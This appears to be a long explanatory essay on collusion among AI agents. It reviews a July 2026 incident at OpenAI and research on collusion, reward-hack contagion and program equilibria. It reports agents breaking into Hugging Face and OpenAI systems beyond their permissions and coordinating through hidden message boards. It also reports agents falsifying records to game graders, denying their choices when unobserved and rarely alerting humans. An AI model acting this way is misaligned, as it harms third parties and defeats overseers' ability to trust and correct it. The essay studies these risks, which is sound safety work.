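Nobody checked these labels carefully, so the smaller differences may mean little. But the overall pattern suggests that most agents hoped to gain something for their own task. They had little reason to choose between themselves and the group, because a general way to fool the grader would have helped them all. It is harder to explain why they hardly tried to leave the work to others. The investigators noticed no agents that simply waited to use other agents' discoveries, and only a few explicit trades of favours.

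Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent acknowledged that it was exceeding its instructions, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face. When a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the hesitating agent treated the message as authorisation.

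At least one agent refused to take part because it concluded that another agent was uploading malicious data sets to Hugging Face. OpenAI quotes similar reasoning, including "clearly unethical. We won't." When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private data set to ask for access, another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent complied. The veto shows that the agents still had some scruples, though it is strange that they objected to an email while breaking into a company's servers.

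According to OpenAI, some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data, which qualifies Anderson's remark that there was no sign of any agent trying to stop the others. The remark still holds for reporting, since the AI analysts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. Some of these agents thought reporting was not their job, or saw no way to do it. Others took their concerns to the message board, as if it were the proper authority.

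### Training and the missed warnings

OpenAI had taught its models to work with other agents. In some training tasks, a model can start subagents and exchange information with them through an official tool. OpenAI believes that the models generalised from this and looked for other ways to communicate when the tool was absent. Typically, an agent would leave a note in a shared system, often as a memory aid, and another agent would find it and realise that it was not alone. Such communication was rare in training, but training reinforced it. During one run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

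Training had rewarded cheating as well. One agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI also found that agents that did more reasoning were more likely to join the board. A persistent model working on an impossible task had a reason to look for help and plenty of time to find it.

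This explanation rests on OpenAI's own analysis, because the outside investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. It is plausible, particularly because a board already existed when OpenAI trained the research model. But OpenAI also found that agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they had the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get. Instructions may therefore restrain trained behaviour more than the small effect of team instructions in Anthropic's game-building groups would suggest. OpenAI does not say, though, whether the agents also stopped writing to each other.

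Several warning signs appeared before July. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package repository asking other agents to upload it if they found it. Other agents discovered such notes the next day and began leaving their own. By 26 May agents had obtained unauthorised internet access, partly with information from these notes. Around the same time an internal team saw cases of disallowed internet access and an agent using the shared notes.

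On 27 June, staff following up a security alert found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the repository as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents overloaded the repository and it failed. OpenAI's security team discovered that somebody had gained administrator access, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the system, incidentally erasing the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to leave messages.

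OpenAI states that the leaders who handled the July failure did not know about the board or understand its significance. But people at the company had seen agents using it in late May, and staff had identified it on 27 June. The company had already learned what agents could do with a shared repository, so the failure was partly one of communication among people.

The monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on these tests either. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which cover such tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI already knew what to look for when it improved the monitors.

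### What the investigators could check

Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main board. To test how complete this material was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent behind each. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and probably identified the author of six more. From this they estimate that they had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board. Earlier, when they had about 285 transcripts, they were missing most of it.

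OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the published text. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could not run the research model themselves, and they did not study the break-in at OpenAI that followed on 19 July.

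The investigation's most serious limitation was its reliance on AI analysts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than the three investigators could read, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, did most of the reading. These agents overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two data sets in another. Greenblatt and the other investigators corrected the errors they found but expect that others remain.

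The analysts could also be too generous to the agents they were studying. One agent had used stolen credentials to open a malicious draft pull request at Hugging Face and had described it as a harmless diagnostic test. The analyst did not make clear that this description was deceptive. A second analyst thought the first might have exaggerated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the pull request. The investigators saw no sign that either analyst was lying, but they could not rule out that Sol had slanted its findings.

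The investigators found that agents had falsified entries in their own records in about 7% of the transcripts. All of these appeared to be small tests aimed at the automated grader. OpenAI says, however, that no attempt it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors see.

The main facts do not depend much on the AI analysts' judgement. The messages exist, the counts come mostly from simple searches, and Hugging Face detected the attack independently. The agents' motives and the sophistication of their organisation are much less certain, and the analysts may have exaggerated the sophistication.

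### A second group on a public wiki

Nine days after these reports, Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. They had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a 25-year-old German wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and OpenAI later confirmed this.

These agents had a different kind of task: looking up facts online in several timed rounds, with long pauses in between. OpenAI had allowed them to read the internet but not to write to it, but they found a way to write to it anyway. They first edited the wiki on 24 May, and initially used it mainly to save useful links. From 16 June they wrote to each other directly, asking for answers and pooling results. One agent noticed that the site's administrator was deleting their pages and made a backup that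 it expected to last longer.

The posts carried 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The agents chose their own names, so this is only a rough guide to how many there were. Von Arx and the co-authors could read what the agents posted but not their reasoning, so they know less about these agents' motives than METR and Redwood know about those of the July agents. Von Arx and the co-authors think this was probably a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

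Agents also used other sites. Fortune (2026) reported that they had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and had exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites while working on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding more. Any count from such a search is probably too low, because the volunteers can only find pages that still exist and that they think to look for.

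The German wiki received its first visits from internet addresses connected with OpenAI on 21 June, and the agents' edits almost stopped the next day. According to collusion.wiki, this suggests that OpenAI had discovered the board and intervened. If so, people at OpenAI had seen agents using two separate improvised boards before the July tests began. Neither of the August reports explicitly mentions the wiki.

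### A warning or an accident

Ajeya Cotra, speaking for herself, not METR, considers the incident a major warning and fears it may be the last clear one. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of cheating was a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. By July, hundreds of agents were running research projects that continued after individual agents had stopped. The incident feels to Cotra more than halfway from those earlier cases to a full AI takeover that would begin inside an AI company.

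In Cotra's scenario, agents secretly keep a group of copies running on the company's computers. They weaken the systems that could expose them and draw newer models into the group, while the company hands over more and more of its work to AI. Cotra expects leading models to be capable of the first step, a hidden and lasting presence, by about the end of February 2027, but does not predict a takeover by that date.

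In July, OpenAI (2026) first described its models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and willing to go to extremes for a narrow goal. The investigators later found that most of the agents focused more on the grader than on stolen solutions, but that is still a narrow goal. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, similarly called the wiki case "the latest accidental cyberattack" in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

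Other sceptics were more concerned with OpenAI than with its agents. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins dismisses the July announcement as more public relations than apology. His criticism is a reason to be wary of the company's more dramatic language, but it is little help in judging the agents' behaviour, which outsiders have since examined.

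In August OpenAI attributed the attack on Hugging Face to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. On the same day it called the incident a "warning shot". The attack may well have needed an unusual combination of circumstances, but the communication between agents apparently did not. The wiki agents were looking up facts, and nothing published so far suggests that their questions were impossible, yet they built a board and used it to cheat. OpenAI researchers also told the METR and Redwood investigators that the models involved had tended to create improvised boards since at least May. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, suggests such escapes may be "the new normal", and worries most about agents inventing their own ways to communicate.

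The narrow-goal reading is probably correct about what most of the agents wanted. That is only slightly reassuring, because a mistaken belief about a grader was enough to get about 700 agents to join an attack on another company. For Cotra's forecast to come true, however, agents would also have to want something that mattered beyond the test and hide it from people for months. In July they rarely seemed to think about human observers. Cotra accepts that they were not trying hard to be stealthy, but argues that they could easily have been stealthy if they had been worried about people instead of an automated grader. The July transcripts can't settle that, since so few of the agents tried.

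## What leads AI agents to join in collusion

Whether an AI agent joins in collusion depends on factors that researchers can add or remove. An incentive is something the agent gains by joining, such as a higher score. An opportunity is a way to act together, such as a private channel or the power to approve each other's code. The agent may also have an example, meaning evidence that other agents already collude, or an instruction to collude. Nobody instructed the July 2026 agents to collude, but they were trying to pass a test that many of them found impossible, they could all write to one repository, and they could read what others had tried.

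An experiment that tells agents to collude measures their ability to do it, so researchers who want to measure inclination have to leave the instruction out and see whether the agents collude anyway. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) measures ability. In its experiment, a board of agents decides whether to merge a code change with a hidden flaw, such as a password written into the code. The researchers gave the colluding agents a private motive to approve the change and a cover story that sounded like a reasonable engineering trade-off. The colluders succeeded in 316 of 504 attempts, or about 63%. That result should worry an owner who relies on agents to review code, but it doesn't show how often agents would want to collude, because the researchers supplied the motive.

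### When joining pays

In the online shop, agents A and B each submitted one correct change and one faulty one, and scored a point for each change the other approved. A reviewer lost nothing by approving a faulty change. Suppose the owner also awards a reviewer half a point for each fault it reports. In the table, A's score comes first.

| | B approves A's fault | B reports A's fault |
|---|---|---|
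| A approves B's fault | 2, 2 | 1, 2.5 |
| A reports B's fault | 2.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so agents that meet only once do better by reporting.

If they review each other repeatedly, collusion can pay. Suppose that each agent approves everything until the other reports it, and reports every fault from then on. Let *p* be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. An agent that breaks the arrangement gains half a point now and loses half a point in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is *p*/(1 − *p*), so staying in pays when

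0.5 × *p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ 0.5,

which means when *p* is at least 1/2.

An audit changes the sum. Suppose the owner discovers each merged fault with probability *q* and takes 4 points from its author. Colluding is then worth 2 − 4*q* per round instead of 2, and the condition becomes

(0.5 − 4*q*) × *p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ 0.5.

If the owner catches one fault in ten, collusion is worthwhile only when *p* is at least 5/6, and if the owner catches one in eight, it is never worthwhile.

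The other inputs matter because, in this example, an agent that expects its partner to report has no reason to approve. It needs a reason to trust its partner, which a private channel or the sight of other agents colluding can provide. But the calculation assumes that an agent cares only about its score. Experiments can test whether agents respond to incentives and opportunities this way.

### Rewards and secret channels

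In *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews*, Za, Panos and colleagues gave agents an incentive to get backdoored code (code with a deliberate hidden weakness) past their peers, but little help in coordinating. Six of the seven models submitted impaired code in 34.9% to 75.9% of attempts. GPT-5 largely refused, submitting it in 10% or less. Models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families also asked other saboteurs to review their code in 29.2% to 38.5% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

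The preference is modest, since more than 60% of the requests still went to other reviewers. It might not reflect an understanding between saboteurs, because an agent that simply looked for lenient reviewers could produce the same pattern. Za and colleagues describe it only as possible selective coordination.

The auditing framework *Colosseum* focuses on opportunity. Its agents share a task with a known best joint solution, and the framework measures how far the group falls short of it. *Colosseum* reports that most models tended to collude once the researchers set up a secret channel between some of the agents. However, agents often planned to collude in their messages and then chose actions that did not carry out the plan, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Judging the agents by their messages alone would therefore overestimate the damage, which is also a reason to be cautious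 about experiments that measure only whether agents agree to something.

### The offer of a secret advantage

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would accept tools for colluding if they were free to decline. They used two games with four players each. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down, make claims about them that may be false, and can challenge the previous player's claim. In Cleanup, players collect apples but must also clean a river, because pollution stops the apples from growing.

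The researchers offered one player a tool, either a private channel or a strategic hint, and told it that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. If the player accepted, it named a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. Refusing carried no penalty. The researchers supplied the opportunity, and they created an incentive by instructing players to maximise their survival and points, but they gave no example and did not order the player to accept.

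Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The explicit instruction to maximise explains only part of this. When the researchers removed that instruction, all eight models with publicly available weights behaved as before. GPT-4.1 accepted the hint 14% of the time instead of 100%, but still always accepted the channel.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every offer that called the tools unfair. When the offer instead described the same tools only as private and exclusive, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time. Both models accepted harmless tools described in the same wording at most 37% of the time, so they were not simply accepting anything described neutrally.

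Explicit ethical warnings instead cut acceptance to between 0% and 16% among the larger models, though three of the smallest still accepted at least 55% of the time. Adding a warning about possible penalties lowered acceptance among those three to between 33% and 65%. The payoff example predicts the drop from the penalty warning, but not the much larger effect of merely mentioning ethics.

The players may have seen accepting the offer as following the rules rather than giving in to temptation, because Liar's Bar involves bluffing and the offer appeared to come from the game's designer. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the designer from the offer, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell from 100% to 52% and that of the small model Qwen2.5-7B fell to zero, but most models accepted as often as before. Deference to the designer therefore explains some of the acceptances, but probably not most.

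Four newer models also took the test in Liar's Bar. The table shows how often they accepted, in 50 trials for each figure.

| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Hint, described as unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hint, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

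The newer models were more selective about offers described as unfair, but accepted nearly all the neutral ones. Claude Opus 5 always accepted the unfair channel but never the unfair hint. This suggests that small details of an offer can affect a model's choice more than any general tendency to accept or reject unfair offers.

The possibility of inspection also affected agents' choices. When the prompt added that an outside evaluator could inspect the decision, Sol's acceptance of the unfair hint fell from 68% to 36%, and Opus 5's acceptance of the unfair channel fell from 100% to 20%. This suggests that the agents weighed the risk of getting caught. Claude Sonnet 5 doesn't fit this explanation, because it refused even neutral offers whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, including one that could not see its decision, possibly because it suspected a test.

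The researchers later asked the newer models whether they had accepted the tool. The models denied it in 72 of 456 cases, and in almost all of those the questioner had no access to the record. Sonnet 5 denied it every time the questioner could see only its report. But it also denied accepting some fair tools, so its denials are weak evidence that it was hiding collusion in particular.

Four small models then played with the tools. When partners had a channel in Liar's Bar, their rate of challenging claims fell from 98% to 31%, and their average score rose from about 10 points per game to 32. Nearly three-quarters of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. The results for the hint are weaker evidence of an inclination to collude, because the researchers' hint itself told partners not to challenge one another.

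Whether collusion happens also depends on which partner an agent chooses. GPT-4.1 named Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner in 97% of the hint offers it accepted, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 95%. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% and 5% of the offers they accepted led to an alliance. One agent that reliably refuses can prevent much collusion, at least if the others keep asking it.

### Price fixing that nobody requested

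Anthropic's pricing game comes closer to showing an inclination to collude. The researchers gave the sellers a profit motive, but no instruction to cooperate or example of cooperation. All sellers paid the same wholesale price. The game is based on Bertrand competition, an economic model in which customers buy from the cheapest seller, so each seller gains by slightly undercutting the others until the price falls close to cost.

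When the sellers had a private channel, one agent warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and the sellers then agreed on minimum prices. The payoff example explains this agreement well, since they met repeatedly and each would have lost future profits by starting a price war. A seller can also see immediately when a rival undercuts it, whereas an agent that approves faulty code may not learn for some time whether its partner has done the same for it.

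Matching prices are harder to interpret when the agents have no channel. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but sellers who compete hard should also end up with identical prices, just above cost. Collusion would keep prices further above cost, and Anthropic reports only that the prices matched. The version with a channel is much stronger evidence of collusion because the agents wrote down what they were doing.

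### A teammate's accepted cheat

An example can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent gains nothing from cooperating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, recording each experiment's method and success criteria in advance. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

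When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, but the one that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record used three models.

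| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's high rate without any example seems to come from one sentence telling teams that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests. Lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for agents with an empty team record and no such sentence. A harmless description of how the system works can therefore give agents an incentive to cheat, even when a rule forbids it.

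To separate the effect of seeing a cheat from the effect of seeing it approved, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. The odds of copying it were about 22 times higher if it was labelled "accepted" than if it was rejected, unlabelled or later overturned. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate cut copying from 96% to 68%. Rejection reduced copying, but most agents still copied a rejected cheat. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

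An agent that sees a teammate's cheating code marked as accepted may cheat too, either because the label gives permission or because the code shows how. Rejecting the code removes the permission but leaves the method visible. Vaid considers both explanations, and both are probably needed. Lone agents that saw a working cheat as an anonymous snippet cheated in 12 of 60 cases, compared with 4 without the snippet, so seeing the method has some effect by itself. Telling them that an accepted teammate had written the snippet made no further difference, so approval doesn't always have the strong effect it had in the team records.

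Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. In each network the researchers planted one cheater and 64 honest agents. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Some agents cheated even without a cheat to copy. In another experiment, agents that saw six honest teammates fail cheated 14% of the time, while almost none cheated when the record of teammates' work was empty. Impossible tasks may make groups more likely to cheat partly because each agent can see that honest work is failing.

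These effects seem to depend on what an agent has just read. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

An honest agent could interrupt the spread of cheating by speaking up early. When the cheat had no label, a warning in the team chat reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. In a later experiment, 20% of warned agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, but 82% did when the record already marked it as accepted.

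The experiments show how quickly honest agents in a group can start cheating. This isn't quite collusion, because the agents make no agreement and the first cheater gains nothing if others copy it. In the online shop, A can rely on B only if B is willing to approve a fault. Seeing a cheat accepted might be enough to make B willing, but this is uncertain, since Vaid tested only programming problems with a faulty test and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

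### Simulated towns

The company Emergence AI claims to have seen bad behaviour spread over a much longer period. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated worlds that ran for 15 days, each with ten agents that needed energy to survive. The rules forbade theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents had tools to commit some of these offences. Four worlds each ran on a single model, and a fifth mixed several.

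The Gemini 3 Flash world recorded 683 crimes, and the Grok 4.1 Fast world recorded 183 in about four days before it collapsed. The GPT-5-mini agents committed two crimes, but they failed to look after themselves and all died within a week. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 world recorded no crimes, but agents running on Claude did commit crimes in the mixed world, which recorded 352 in total. Emergence AI's own summary, *Emergence World*, suggests that they learned to do so from the other agents.

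Akkil puts the idea more simply in Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve*, saying that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others in the next hour, and that crime spreads in the same way. This fits Vaid's results, but the simulations can't establish it. The Claude agents in the mixed world faced thieves and attackers, so they may have stolen to survive or fought back without learning any new norm. The company also suggests that the mixture may have limited escalation, since the mixed world had fewer crimes than the Gemini world. If so, the results give reasons both for and against mixed groups.

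The published crime counts come from one run of each world, although Emergence AI says repeated runs gave similar overall patterns. It also says it makes no causal claims about the models. The company has a commercial interest. Tech Monitor reports that it builds agent systems for businesses, and that its study recommends stronger guardrails based on formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system obeys its rules. However, Akkil and colleagues have released their prompts and logs, so outsiders can check what happened.

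In September the company ran eight more simulations. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reports that agents could easily team up to get around safety restrictions. Such a result is evidence of an inclination to collude only if the agents' instructions neither suggested nor rewarded it.

### Agents that fought or refused

Instances of one model don't automatically take each other's side, as the sabotage between Anthropic's translating agents showed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours. The agents shut down one another's programs and sometimes disguised hostile code as another agent's work. The researchers set up the conflict and did not tell the agents about each other, so the experiment shows how strongly an agent may pursue its own instructions, not that agents dislike working together.

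Many agents made peace once they understood the situation. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, whereas most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. An Opus 4.8 agent that had used a hidden program against the others admitted, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon". Owners would usually want a truce, especially if the agents also ask a human to step in. But to reach one, agents must understand what other agents want and be able to make a credible offer, and they need the same abilities to collude.

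Other agents refused to misbehave. When it could see an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's cases. This is more convincing than refusal alone because the agent also told the people in charge what was wrong. But refusal is not a fixed trait of a company's models. Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Claude Sonnet 4.5's response to neutral wording also suggests that refusal is not fixed.

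### Help between instances

The payoff example explains why an agent helps others when it expects help in return, but not altruism, where an agent gives something up for another instance and expects nothing back. Some of the July agents ended their runs so that others could learn about the grader. An agent that is about to stop has no chance of another round, so under the example's reasoning it should never give anything up to help. Most of those agents had little left to lose, so their sacrifices were smaller than they looked, but a selfish agent would still have had no reason to volunteer.

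In other cases, the agents' motives are less clear. According to Anderson, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that instances of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. An agent may leave an account behind to help later agents, or it may just not have deleted the account.

Altruism can be modelled by having A value each point B scores as *w* points of its own. In a single round without audits, if A approves B's fault, A gives up the half-point reward for reporting it and B gains one point. A therefore approves whenever *w* is greater than 1/2, regardless of what B does or how soon the work ends. If A values B's score as much as its own, the owner would have to offer a reward of more than one point per reported fault to get A to report. Separating the agents after each round would remove a selfish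 agent's reason to collude, but it would not change A's choice.

Two instances might also cooperate without caring about each other. If they run on the same weights and face the same choice, A may reason that B will probably do whatever A does. Approving then earns each of them 2 points instead of 1.5, even in a single round. The evidence that current agents act on this reasoning is weak. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy, but they also all betrayed one another at the same moment. In another experiment, agents shared a system with limited capacity, and each tried to push its own jobs through. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

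The July agents' apparent altruism might therefore come from concern for other instances, from training that rewarded teamwork, or from giving up almost nothing by helping. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to hold the scores fixed and change only whether the partner runs on the same weights, which none of these experiments did.

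## Agreements between programs that can read each other's code

Two selfish agents that meet only once have no reason to approve each other's faulty code, because neither can rely on the other to do the same. If each agent were a program that the other could read before acting, each could check what the other would do instead of having to trust it. Game theorists have proved that such programs can cooperate even if they meet only once, but the proofs rely on assumptions that today's language models mostly don't satisfy.

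The usual test is a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by defecting whether B cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), and the same is true for B. Both therefore defect and get 1, though each would get 3 if both cooperated. Promises don't help, because each player would still gain by breaking them. "Cooperating" here only means helping the other player, so for two colluding reviewers it would mean approving each other's faulty code.

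### A program that cooperates with its copies

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. A player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 3. If B switches to any other program, the texts differ, so A's program defects and B gets at most 1. The same applies if A switches. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so the two copies form what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. The players don't need to trust each other, because B cannot prepare to defect without changing the text that A's program reads.

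The weakness of this program is that it compares the text of the code and ignores what the code does. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes both programs defect, even though the comment doesn't affect how the copy runs. The same happens if one player writes the rule in Python and the other in C++. A player could list other acceptable texts, but someone would have to think of each one in advance.

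### Proving that the other program will cooperate

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison of texts with a mathematical proof. Its program, FairBot, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can also cover statements about programs because any text can be encoded as a number. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot cooperates only with programs that will cooperate in return, so no opponent can exploit it.

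The outcome is harder to see when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Because each one's choice depends on the other's, it seems that neither would find a proof and both would defect. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none solved it at first.

In fact both cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that Peano arithmetic can prove a statement of the form "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can also prove P itself. For the two FairBots, the argument goes as follows.

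1. Let X be the statement "A's program cooperates" and Y the statement "B's program cooperates".
2. A's program cooperates if it finds a proof of Y. So if Y is provable, X is true.
3. B's program cooperates if it finds a proof of X. So if X is provable, Y is true.
4. A proof of "X and Y" contains a proof of each. So if "X and Y" is provable, then "X and Y" is true.
5. Peano arithmetic can prove the conclusion of step 4, because it follows from the text of the two programs.
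6. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove "X and Y". Each program finds the proof it was looking for, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem has a fairly short proof. Write P for "X and Y", and let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then P is true". Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves. Suppose that S is provable. Then Peano arithmetic can also prove that S is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. Combining this with S itself gives a proof of P. So if S is provable, P is provable, and by step 4, P is then true. But "if S is provable, then P is true" is the sentence S, so this argument proves S. Since S is provable, P is true.

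FairBots can cooperate even if their programmers used different languages or somewhat different axioms, because the proofs are about what a program does. However, FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could have gotten 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

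PrudentBot's extra test needs slightly stronger axioms than Peano arithmetic. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because there is no proof that the program will cooperate. To show that no such proof exists, PrudentBot has to assume that Peano arithmetic contains no contradictions, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about itself.

### What proofs and simulations cost

The original FairBot cannot run on a real computer, because it may have to search through infinitely many proofs. Critch's version considers only proofs of up to *k* characters. Critch proved a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and showed that two such programs cooperate if *k* is large enough. The programs can differ in design and limit, but each must allow longer proofs when the other program's text is longer. If *k* is too small, they find no proof and defect.

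A large *k* makes the search enormous. An alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10^170 texts of 100 characters, far too many for a program to try. A cleverer search might find a particular proof quickly, but nobody has made this practical in general. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues worked out, without running the searches, how a collection of these programs would play against one another. They proved what each search would find and checked the proofs in Lean, using about 159,000 lines of code, most of which Claude models wrote.

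The outcome of some pairings is still unknown. If a program cooperates only because its search failed, the other program has to prove that the search failed. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof doesn't always fit within the same length limit, and nobody knows whether it fits in these pairings.

Small changes to the rule can also reverse the outcome. Duclaux and colleagues study a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. When two copies meet, Löb's theorem gives them a proof that both will defect, and they do, even though the rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's. When the program meets FairBot, it cooperates and FairBot defects, so it gets 0 and FairBot gets 5. The outcome of this second pairing was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their set of axioms.

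*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids proofs by having the program run its opponent and copy its opponent's choice. Two programs that did only this would never finish, because each simulation would start another. Oesterheld's program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. When two copies meet, the chain of simulations ends after 1/ε runs on average, or 20 runs if ε is 0.05. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program simulating it copies that choice, and so on back to the start.

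Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. In the online shop, repeated reviews made collusion worthwhile if another round was likely enough. The simulations work similarly to those rounds but take place within a single meeting, and the chance of another simulation is 1 − ε.

The drawback is that the program sometimes cooperates with an opponent that defects. A constant defector gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4ε. When ε is 0.05, this average is 1.2, so the opponent would still do better by cooperating, which would get it 3. Oesterheld's program averages 0.95 against the defector, slightly less than the 1 it would get by always defecting.

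Running time is a more serious problem, as *A failed solution to open-source game theory* notes. If each program runs the other twice before deciding and ε is 0.05, each run starts 1.9 more on average, so the process may never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows that programs of this kind can reach many more agreements if they share a source of random numbers. Without one, they cannot reach some of the equilibria that Tennenholtz found.

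*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines how programs that use proofs can also cooperate with programs that use simulations. If FairBot can prove that Oesterheld's program will cooperate, FairBot cooperates, and then Oesterheld's program certainly cooperates too. Löb's theorem therefore applies as before. This matters for oversight because two agents could collude even if their developers had chosen different methods.

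### Agents whose decisions come from weights

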